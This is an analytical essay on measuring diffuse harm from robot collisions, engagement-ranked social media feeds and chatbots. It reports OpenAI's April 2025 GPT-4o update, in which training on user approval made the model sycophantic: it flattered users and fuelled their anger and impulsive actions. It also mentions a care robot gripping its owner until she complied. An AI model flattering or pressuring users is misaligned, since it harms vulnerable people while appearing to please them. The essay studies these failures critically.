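A robot cannot wait for a collision to find out how hard it will be, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the calculation step by step. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh. When a robot moving at speed v hits a resting arm, the flesh compresses until the robot and the arm are moving at the same speed.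 At that moment the compression is greatest, and the flesh has absorbed an energy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2.$$

A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest speed at which the robot may arrive:

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}.$$

For the forearm, the specification uses a mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 40,000 N/m. It counts the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so a robot with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. With the impact limit of 320 N, the robot may move at up to about 1.2 metres per second, roughly walking pace.

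An arm pinned against a table cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which the specification does not explicitly do. Under this assumption, the same force limit allows a speed of only 0.5 metres per second, and the clamping limit of 160 N allows 0.25 metres per second.

The formula also gives a company that wants a faster robot an incentive to make it lighter or give it a larger, rounder contact surface. Both changes make a collision less painful.

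### How researchers found the onset of pain

The pressure limits for clamping come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. For *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal industry workers. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the body, three times each. At most points, the force rose by 5 N per second. Participants held a button and pressed it when the pressure first became painful, and the plunger then withdrew.

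Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the index fingertip of the weaker hand, the median threshold was 58 N, but the most sensitive tenth of participants felt pain at 35 N or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 N or more. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N. Women had lower thresholds than men, metalworkers tended to have higher ones than everyone else, and age made little difference.

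To check repeatability, the researchers also tested 20 participants twice with the same examiner and another 20 with two different examiners. Averaged over all the body points, more than 90% of the variation in force thresholds came from lasting differences between people, so measurement error accounted for little of it. Measurements at individual points were less consistent. Muttray and colleagues considered the pressure readings good enough to set limits for a group but not to assess one person.

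The standards committee then had to reduce this spread to a single number for each point. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later study with 112 participants, reports that the committee chose the 75th percentile. About three in four participants had therefore already reported pain by the time the pressure reached the limit, though people often describe it as a limit at the onset of pain. A limit at the 10th percentile would have spared nine in ten of them. At the fingertip, that is 84 N/cm², less than a third of the actual limit.

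The limits protect people from injury much better than from pain. In 12,047 measurements at Mainz, ten participants developed 16 small bruises, none of which appeared until the second round of measurements. The later study cites early evidence that bruising or swelling from blunt contact starts at about three times the level that first causes pain. It questions whether pain limits are too cautious, since they make robots slower, and calls for a discussion of limits based on injury. A committee that accepted this argument would be deciding how much pain workers should tolerate for the sake of productivity, which pain experiments cannot settle.

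The force limits had a weaker basis. ISO took them from a survey of earlier literature and treated them as provisional. The 112-person study tested impacts with a pendulum and clamping with a hand-cranked press, and it proposed replacement limits based on what participants reported.

All this work relies on people's accounts of their own sensations. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) funded the Mainz study. Its *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as something the brain perceives and evaluates, which varies in the same person over time. Muttray and colleagues warn that force and pressure, despite their physical units, are surrogates for human sensations. The 112-person study could not establish how precisely participants had judged the onset of pain, or whether some had stopped too early or too late.

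Pain, like fear, cannot be observed directly. The pain limits work because researchers collected reports of pain in a laboratory, from people who had no obvious reason to hide it, and converted the reports into newtons before any robot had to follow the rule. The robot never asks a worker whether a collision hurt, so it cannot gain anything by influencing the answer. The method also needs a physical quantity that reliably correlates with the sensation, as pressure does with pain from contact.

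### Testing a robot, and the revision of 2025

To test a robot, an engineer puts a measuring device where a hand or arm might be and lets the robot run into it. The device uses a spring and a cushion to imitate the stiffness of the body part, because the same collision produces a higher force against something hard. Fraunhofer IFF, the German institute that ran the 112-person study, notes that ISO/TS 15066 specifies the stiffness values for such instruments. Sensors record the force and pressure, and the engineer compares the readings with the limits for that part of the body.

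The Belgian technology centre Sirris pointed out that the specification gave little further guidance on how to carry out the test. ISO later published test methods separately, in ISO/PAS 5672. The German accident insurers have also developed a collision device with human-like mechanical properties, and DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* recommends it for workplace checks.

In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part now includes the force and pressure limits, with the numbers unchanged. Zanella and colleagues note that the revised standard applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, and no longer to the robots themselves. A robot with soft, rounded arms may be safe when it moves foam blocks but dangerous when it holds a knife. The first part of the standard divides robots into two classes, and ANSI, the American standards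 institute, lists a new method for determining the maximum force of a Class I robot among the changes.

The revised standard (ISO, 2025) still covers only industry. It excludes healthcare, household products and service robots in places open to the public, so none of these limits would apply to the care robot. Muttray and colleagues also caution against applying their results to people who are ill, and their oldest participant was 16 years younger than the robot's owner.

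### What a force limit leaves out

In the earlier example, the care robot held its owner's arm with 150 N of force until she took her pill, causing her distress of 9 out of 10. The industrial limit for clamping a forearm is 160 N. If the robot's grip covered 50 square centimetres, the average pressure would be 3 N/cm², compared with a limit of 180 N/cm² at the forearm muscle. The robot would therefore meet both limits. ISO did not write the specification for this situation, and it treats clamping as an accident to prevent. But one cannot tell an accidental squeeze from coercion by force and pressure alone.

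A robot can also cause stress without touching anyone, so it can pass a force test and still cause this harm. In *Physiological and subjective responses to articulated robot motion*, Kulić and Croft (2007) had 36 people sit facing a robot arm that moved at different speeds without touching them. They compared an ordinary method of planning the arm's path with one designed to reduce the danger to the person. Participants rated how anxious, calm and surprised they felt, while sensors recorded their heart rate, sweat and activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. Participants reported more anxiety and surprise when the arm moved faster, and the safer paths reduced this effect at high speed.

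A robot's distance and path seem to matter too. In *Analyzing the effects of human-aware motion planning on close-proximity human–robot collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had 20 people work with a robot that either took the shortest path or adapted its path to where the person was likely to move. With the adaptive robot, participants reported feeling safer and more comfortable, worked about 15% farther from the robot on average, and finished the task about 6% faster. However, a standard based only on force would give a manufacturer no reason to choose the adaptive robot.

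Both experiments were small and took place in laboratories. They cannot show whether workers get used to a fast robot after a few months or whether the strain builds up. The self-reports are more useful here than the bodily signals, which mainly track arousal. Even so, the experiments give good reason to think that a worker's stress depends on things a force limit does not cover.

The pain studies could not have detected this kind of stress, because their designers excluded it for good reason. In the 112-person study, participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before an impact. This made the pain measurements more accurate, but it also kept participants from seeing the machine come towards them.

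The choice of participants had a similar effect. Muttray and colleagues gave people practice runs to reduce anxiety. Some of the people they approached had declined because they were afraid of pain, and the researchers concluded that very anxious people had probably stayed away. They did not consider this a serious problem, because they expected people who work with robots to be less afraid of a slight squeeze than the general population. That assumption is reasonable for a metalworks, where people who dislike heavy machinery tend not to apply, but not for a nursing home.

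### Ethical harm without a number

Some standards cover distress. BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016, defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. Its examples include stress, anxiety, embarrassment and humiliation. Under this definition, a robot can harm someone without touching them or making them ill.

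The guide calls for an ethical risk assessment, much like the one designers would carry out for physical dangers, and does not set a maximum level of anxiety. Designers look for ethical hazards (possible sources of ethical harm), consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and find ways to reduce the risk. They should then check the result, for example by consulting users or experts.

The care robot's designer might list repeated warnings about ice as a hazard and fear of going out as the harm. The designer could limit the robot to one warning a day and ask a nurse to interview the owner after a month. If the owner has stopped leaving the house, the interview has a good chance of revealing it. This process depends heavily on the designer thinking of the hazard, and on someone being willing to change the robot if the interview reveals harm.

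Engineers have a strong reply to proposals of this kind, because they have already tried working with a broad duty. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016), a guide by the robot gripper maker Robotiq, reports that under the earlier version of ISO 10218, contact with a robot should not cause an injury. That version did not specify how much force was too much or how to measure it. Elena Dominguez, a safety expert at the automation company Pilz, told Robotiq that it had been difficult to know whether a robot satisfied such requirements. Engineers would probably have more trouble applying a rule against "humiliation" than one against "injury".

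A numerical pain limit lets an inspector fail a robot that exceeds it. Two inspectors with the same instrument should get similar readings, and a manufacturer can run the test before selling the robot. By contrast, a company could complete a long ethical risk assessment and still sell a robot that frightens people, and an inspector would have to argue about whether its precautions were sufficient. Even before the limits were official, they changed what some companies built. At a standards meeting in 2014, Muttray and colleagues learned that some companies had already replaced sharp-edged tools with rounded ones after hearing the study's interim results.

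This is a good argument for keeping the force limits, and it suggests a way to extend them. A committee could set a limit for anxiety about fast-moving arms much as it did for pain. Researchers would vary the speed and distance of an approaching arm and ask a large group of workers to report when they first felt uneasy. The committee would then choose a percentile of those reports as the limit. The resulting rule might be a maximum speed within half a metre of a person's head, which an inspector could check with a camera and a tape measure.

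A limit for unease would be less exact than the one for pain, since unease also depends on noise, experience and whether the worker can see what the robot is about to do. But fingertip pain thresholds varied about threefold between the most and least sensitive tenths of participants, and the committee still set a useful limit. The method is much less promising for a robot that talks. A gentle reminder and a threat about nursing homes can have the same volume, length and speed, so an inspector couldn't distinguish them by physical measurement.

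## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A force limit on a robot works because a single collision causes the pain, so an engineer can test one collision to decide whether the robot passes. A social media feed can do harm without any single harmful event. Someone might read 150 posts in a day, none of them shocking, and end up angrier than if the same posts had appeared in a different order.

### How a feed orders posts

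Large platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, which means likes, replies, shares and other things a reader might do. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability p_k that this particular reader will take action k. The company gives each action a weight w_k, and the system adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

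X (formerly Twitter) describes its score this way in its published code. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a recent version of the code, the model predicts about sixty actions, with weights that include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to the platform. The table applies these three weights to four posts with invented probabilities.

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
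|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 8% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.42 |
| A friend's holiday photos | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0.20 |
| News of a council meeting | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Threat to kill a politician | 2% | 12% | 1% | −1.73 |

The insult ranks first because this reader is quite likely to reply to it, and the formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one. The penalty for reports puts the threat last, but the insult would drop below the holiday photos only if the reader were about three times as likely to report it.

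X adjusts the scores before showing the posts. For example, it multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, which would still leave the insult first at 0.32. Companies also change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Earlier documentation, summarised by Social Media Today, gave a weight of 13.5 to a reply and 75 to a reply that the post's author responds to.

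### Why removing bad posts is not enough

Platforms also have content rules, and at X a separate system decides whether a post may appear at all. A rule against threats would remove the fourth post in the table, which already ranked last, and leave the insult at the top.

A stricter rule might forbid any post that raises a typical reader's anger by more than 5 points out of 100. Suppose each insult raises it by half a point and the effects add up over a day. Every insult would pass, but a reader who saw 20 in a day would be 10 points angrier.

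Removing a post also moves the post with the next-highest score into its place in the feed. That post may well provoke replies too, without breaking the rule. Similarly, when a force limit stopped the care robot from holding its owner's arm, it switched to the alarm.

Platforms have good reasons not to ban every post that makes people angry. Insulting a political party is ordinary political speech, and a Facebook employee argued that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

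### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that posts from friends and family would rank above public content, and that posts that started conversations would move up. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

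Facebook also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported, based on internal documents, that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large collection of such documents.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They also used experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. The weights for early 2018 were:

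| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for event replies. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Ten five-word insults from strangers would therefore earn 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as much as 90 likes with a multiplier of 1.

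Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the note on the survey did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. If the survey did not ask about content, Facebook had evidence that people value comments in general but much less evidence about which comments they value.

Some of the results were good. Content shared by close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. In November, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative, and then found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

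Publishers and politicians adapted too. They had never seen the formula, but they could see which of their posts did well, so Goodhart's law still applied. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

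Facebook tried to limit the damage by demoting posts that its systems judged harmful. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that a data scientist found in 2019 that some posts scored too high for demotion to work. A typical post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. A demotion could halve a score, but a post with a billion points would still have enough left to reach the top of the feed.

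Much of the public criticism concerned the "angry" emoji. Like the other reaction emojis, it counted as five likes in the feed ranking in 2017. Facebook cut it to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Merrill and Oremus's presentation would leave most readers thinking that Facebook still rewarded anger.

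Comments, which were worth up to 30 points each in Facebook's ranking, probably did more to reward arguments than the "angry" reaction did. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, against one for a like, the angry reactions would have been worth only about 3% as much as the likes.

Facebook disputed the wider accusation, and a spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of selecting quotations to suggest that the company ignored its own research. He added that researchers had no settled view on social media and well-being. Facebook did act on some of the warnings. In the spring of 2020, it reduced the boost that civic and health posts received if they were likely to attract comments and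 shares as people passed them on. When staff proposed extending this change to other topics, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

The documents are good evidence of what staff found and told executives, but weaker evidence that the change made users or countries angrier overall, because the political parties were describing their own behaviour and had an interest in blaming Facebook. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need to compare similar people, or the same people, with different feeds.

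### Experiments on ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers used Twitter's API to obtain the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one without being told which feed it came from.

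The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread), and readers reported 0.27 SD more anger. For political tweets alone, readers reported 0.37 SD more anger. Readers also felt slightly more sadness, anxiety and happiness, and felt worse about their political opponents.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower. So people did not simply enjoy the anger, at least in politics, but the overall result suggests that ranking gives them something they want. Gizmodo published a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee wrote that use fell immediately wherever the company turned ranking off.

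An alternative is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from each person's 20 or so tweets, the ten that the person rated highest. The chosen tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed, almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's ratings can therefore be flawed too, which also matters for chatbots trained on them. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side.

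That study compared reactions to individual tweets at one point in time. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's X feeds for a week. They recruited American users in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

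After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. People rated how they felt on scales from 0 to 100 in short surveys within the feed.

| Outcome, compared with controls | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, during use | −5.1 | +5.1 |
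| Sadness, during use | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |

In the first group, anyone who scrolled far enough would still find the hostile posts, because the extension deleted nothing. The posts' position alone measurably affected how angry people felt. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

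The changes in warmth were about as large as three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility, but the week's effect may have faded. The estimate for the group with fewer hostile posts is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

More recent work supports the idea that engagement is a poor guide to interest. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study that found X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

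Other results are less worrying. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on the emotions people reported after the experiment, so the extra anger may have been brief. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties two weeks to three months after the experiment began. These findings may be compatible, because Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithm as a whole, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to polarise people. A few points of anger while scrolling also do not amount to lasting distress. The experiments are good evidence that ranking affects feelings in the moment, but they do not settle whether it affects long-term well-being.

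### Measuring a harm across a population

Diffuse harm, as in the case of the 10,000 care robots, can be clear when researchers compare groups even if they can't see it in any individual. They can calculate in advance how large the groups must be to show it.

Suppose a feed raises distress by an average of 0.1 SD. Researchers randomly assign people to this feed or another one, with n people in each group, and compare the average scores. Chance alone makes the difference between the averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n) SD. By convention, researchers report an effect only if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing that line (80% "power"), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The required number of people is therefore

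$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ per group.}$$

Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people, or about 6,300 per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run either trial.

No individual case would reveal such an effect. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the person with the harmful feed would be the more distressed of the two about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed did nothing. But small shifts matter in large populations. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and 5% of people are above the level at which they need help. If everyone's distress rises by 0.1 SD, that share becomes about 6.1%, which means 1.1 million more people needing help among 100 million users.

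The same average could also come from one person in ten getting worse by a full standard deviation while everyone else stayed the same. A trial that reports only averages cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers should also compare the most distressed people in each trial group and look separately at people likely to be vulnerable.

Piccardi and colleagues needed fewer people than the formula suggests for an effect of 0.1 SD. Based on pilot studies, they aimed for 600 participants in one experiment and 500 in the other. Asking the same people before and after reduces the number needed, because it removes much of the variation between them. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces the number from 1,570 to about 565 per group.

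A trial also needs a measure that the feed does not optimise. If a platform ranked posts to improve its survey results, the system might learn to show the survey just after a funny video. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the survey answers did not influence the ranking, and the surveys appeared at equivalent rates and positions for the treatment and control groups. The answers were therefore a held-out measure, which researchers use only to check a system and never to train it or select its actions.

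Even a large trial can miss harm that reaches both the treatment and control groups. If a ranking formula leads parties to post more attacks, people in the control group will read the attacks too, and comparing the groups will understate the harm. Milli and colleagues raise this limitation about the experiment by Guess and colleagues. To detect the change that the Polish and Spanish parties described, Facebook would have had to use different formulas in different countries or communities and compare what people posted there.

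### Rules for one post and rules for the whole feed

A rule that applies to one output at a time suits harms that a single output can cause, such as a threat or the publication of someone's address, but not the effects of ranking. If a reader sees 20 hostile posts a day, and each contributes 0.005 SD to a total effect of 0.1 SD, researchers would need about 628,000 people in each group to detect the contribution of one post. That is 400 times as many as they would need to detect the total effect.

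For a harm like this, a rule has to cover the ranking formula. It could require a company to test each major change on randomly chosen users, and forbid the company from launching the change if average distress rises by more than, say, 0.05 standard deviations. The rule would also have to specify the baseline, because a new formula might cause no more distress than the old one but still cause more than a chronological feed.

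Companies already make decisions this way. Zuckerberg's condition for the 2020 proposal limited the average effect a ranking change could have, but it protected engagement.

If such a rule only required companies to show that they had found no statistically significant harm, a company could pass by running a tiny trial. With 100 people per group, a real effect of 0.1 SD would be significant only about one time in ten. The rule should instead require a trial precise enough to rule out harm above the limit, so that a company with weak evidence fails.

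Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that any effect would be small, while accepting that a larger study might find one. A regulator should be at least as cautious about a company's claim that its feed does not cause distress.

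## A chatbot trained on approval and then graded on distress

Chatbot companies can learn from how users react to replies, much as social media companies learn from how readers react to posts. ChatGPT users can rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings in a way that made the model worse for some users. Six months later, the company published scores from grading replies to people in distress against written descriptions of good and bad behaviour. These scores show whether a reply met a standard rather than whether users liked it, but neither they nor the ratings show how a person felt a month later, which someone would have to ask them.

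### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such an update works. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on ideal replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, with reward signals that rate the model's replies on correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec, whether users like them, and other criteria. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

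OpenAI's April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

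Two harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose a user writes that her sister is plotting against her and that she will cut off all contact tonight.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and encourage her | 4 | 9 |
| Ask what happened and suggest waiting until morning | 8 | 6 |

The reward is the main signal plus a weighted user approval score. If one change gives approval a weight of 0.8, the cautious reply still earns the higher reward, 12.8 to 11.2. A second change of the same size would pass the same test if OpenAI tried it alone. With both changes, the weight is 1.6 and the agreeable reply earns more, 18.4 to 17.6.

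OpenAI said the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. It told people what they wanted to hear, as Herbie does in "Liar!"

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. The company could therefore expect good ratings whether or not the replies were better for people, which made the test a poor substitute for a measure held out of training.

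None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the launch process.

The best warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not clearly identify the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on good metrics despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

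The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when its A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was hard to quantify. This second promise gives expert testers a role like that of the nurse whose ratings the care robot could not influence.

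The testers were right this time, but one case does not show how often such unease is a false alarm, and a company that acted on every vague complaint would release very little. The episode is strong evidence that a model can please users and still treat them badly. The evidence that the ratings alone were to blame is weaker, because OpenAI's explanation came only a week after the launch and included no experiment that separated the thumbs signal from the other changes.

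### Putting a bad reply into words

In August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025), published that month, describes some remaining weaknesses. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly encourage him by responding with curiosity.

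The user in this example is cheerful, so a questionnaire about distress might not detect a problem, and he would probably give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up. Grading the reply correctly requires knowing that sleeplessness and a feeling of invincibility can be signs of mania.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October and published the results later that month in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe the features of a sensitive conversation along with ideal and undesired replies. The guides cover three areas:

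- **Psychosis, mania and related symptoms.** These range from emergencies to isolated delusions. An undesired reply might affirm a belief that has no basis in reality.
- **Self-harm and suicide.** The model should respond safely and direct the person to professional help such as a crisis line.
- **Emotional reliance.** OpenAI separates healthy use from possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

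The company gives two examples of good replies. When a user says he prefers talking to AI over real people, the model thanks him, says it is there to add to what people give him, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. When another user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model takes his fear seriously but tells him that nothing in the sky can do this. It then suggests calming exercises and people he could contact.

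The same gentle sentence can be kind to one user and dangerous to another who is losing touch with reality. A grader using these written guides can take that difference into account, which a force limit could not do. But the guides cover much less than distress in general. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it left the most acute form of depression to its work on suicide. A user who becomes a little more anxious or ashamed every day because of a chatbot might never fall into any of the three areas.

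Clinicians helped write the guides and grade the replies. OpenAI drew on more than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in its network, who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

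How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement expected by chance p_e:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each rejects half of all replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.48. If they still agree on 74% but each rejects only a fifth, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa is 0.19. OpenAI did not say how often clinicians rejected a reply, so its percentages could reflect either moderate or rather weak agreement.

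Some of the disagreement may come from careless grading, which clearer instructions would reduce. But good psychiatrists can also disagree about whether to challenge a delusion immediately or gain the person's trust first. In that case, a single correct grade would hide a real dispute about treatment.

### What the scores measure

Most of OpenAI's published scores are graded by language models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that did not break the company's policies. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, this share rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance.

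The company also estimated the improvement in real conversations and asked clinicians to compare the October version with GPT-4o. To make the three methods easier to compare, the table converts the automated scores into a fall in the rate of bad replies. For self-harm, it uses the automated scores in OpenAI's October post, which rose from 77% to 91%.

| Area | Automated tests | Real conversations (estimate) | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
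|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | −90% | −65% | −39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −61% | −65% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance | −95% | −80% | −42% |

All three methods found an improvement, which is good evidence that the replies got better by OpenAI's standard, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The clinicians' figures are lower, and their different starting point probably doesn't explain why. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that figure and the clinicians' 39% applied to the same conversations, the October update would have removed at most about 19% of the remaining non-ideal replies. The conversations were different, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated graders did.

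The choice of test cases also makes the rise from 0.273 look larger. OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Hard cases are useful because a model that already scores 99% has little room to show progress. But some of the older models' failures were probably due to chance, so a new model would probably score higher on those cases even if it were no better overall.

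A more basic limitation is that the graders never see what happens to the user. Suppose a lonely man tells ChatGPT that he has nobody else to talk to. The model replies warmly, mentions the value of friends and suggests a local club, so the reply passes. It would get the same grade whether he joined the club, felt that even a machine was trying to get rid of him, or found the reply so kind that he spent the next evening with ChatGPT too.

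OpenAI uses the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. Even if the test conversations are new to the model, they are graded by the standard it was trained to meet. If the taxonomies are wrong about what helps people, a rising score would not reveal the mistake.

Clinicians' grades are still a better measure than thumbs ratings when the user is in a crisis. A clinician can recognise that agreeing with a delusion is dangerous even if the user loves the reply, and nobody should wait for a month of follow-up data before correcting it. The grades are least informative about dependence, because the harm depends on what the person does with the rest of the day.

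### Finding a few people among millions

To estimate how many users are in trouble, OpenAI has to detect them from what they write. In October 2025, it estimated these rates:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

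In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit indicators, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap because one person can show several signs.

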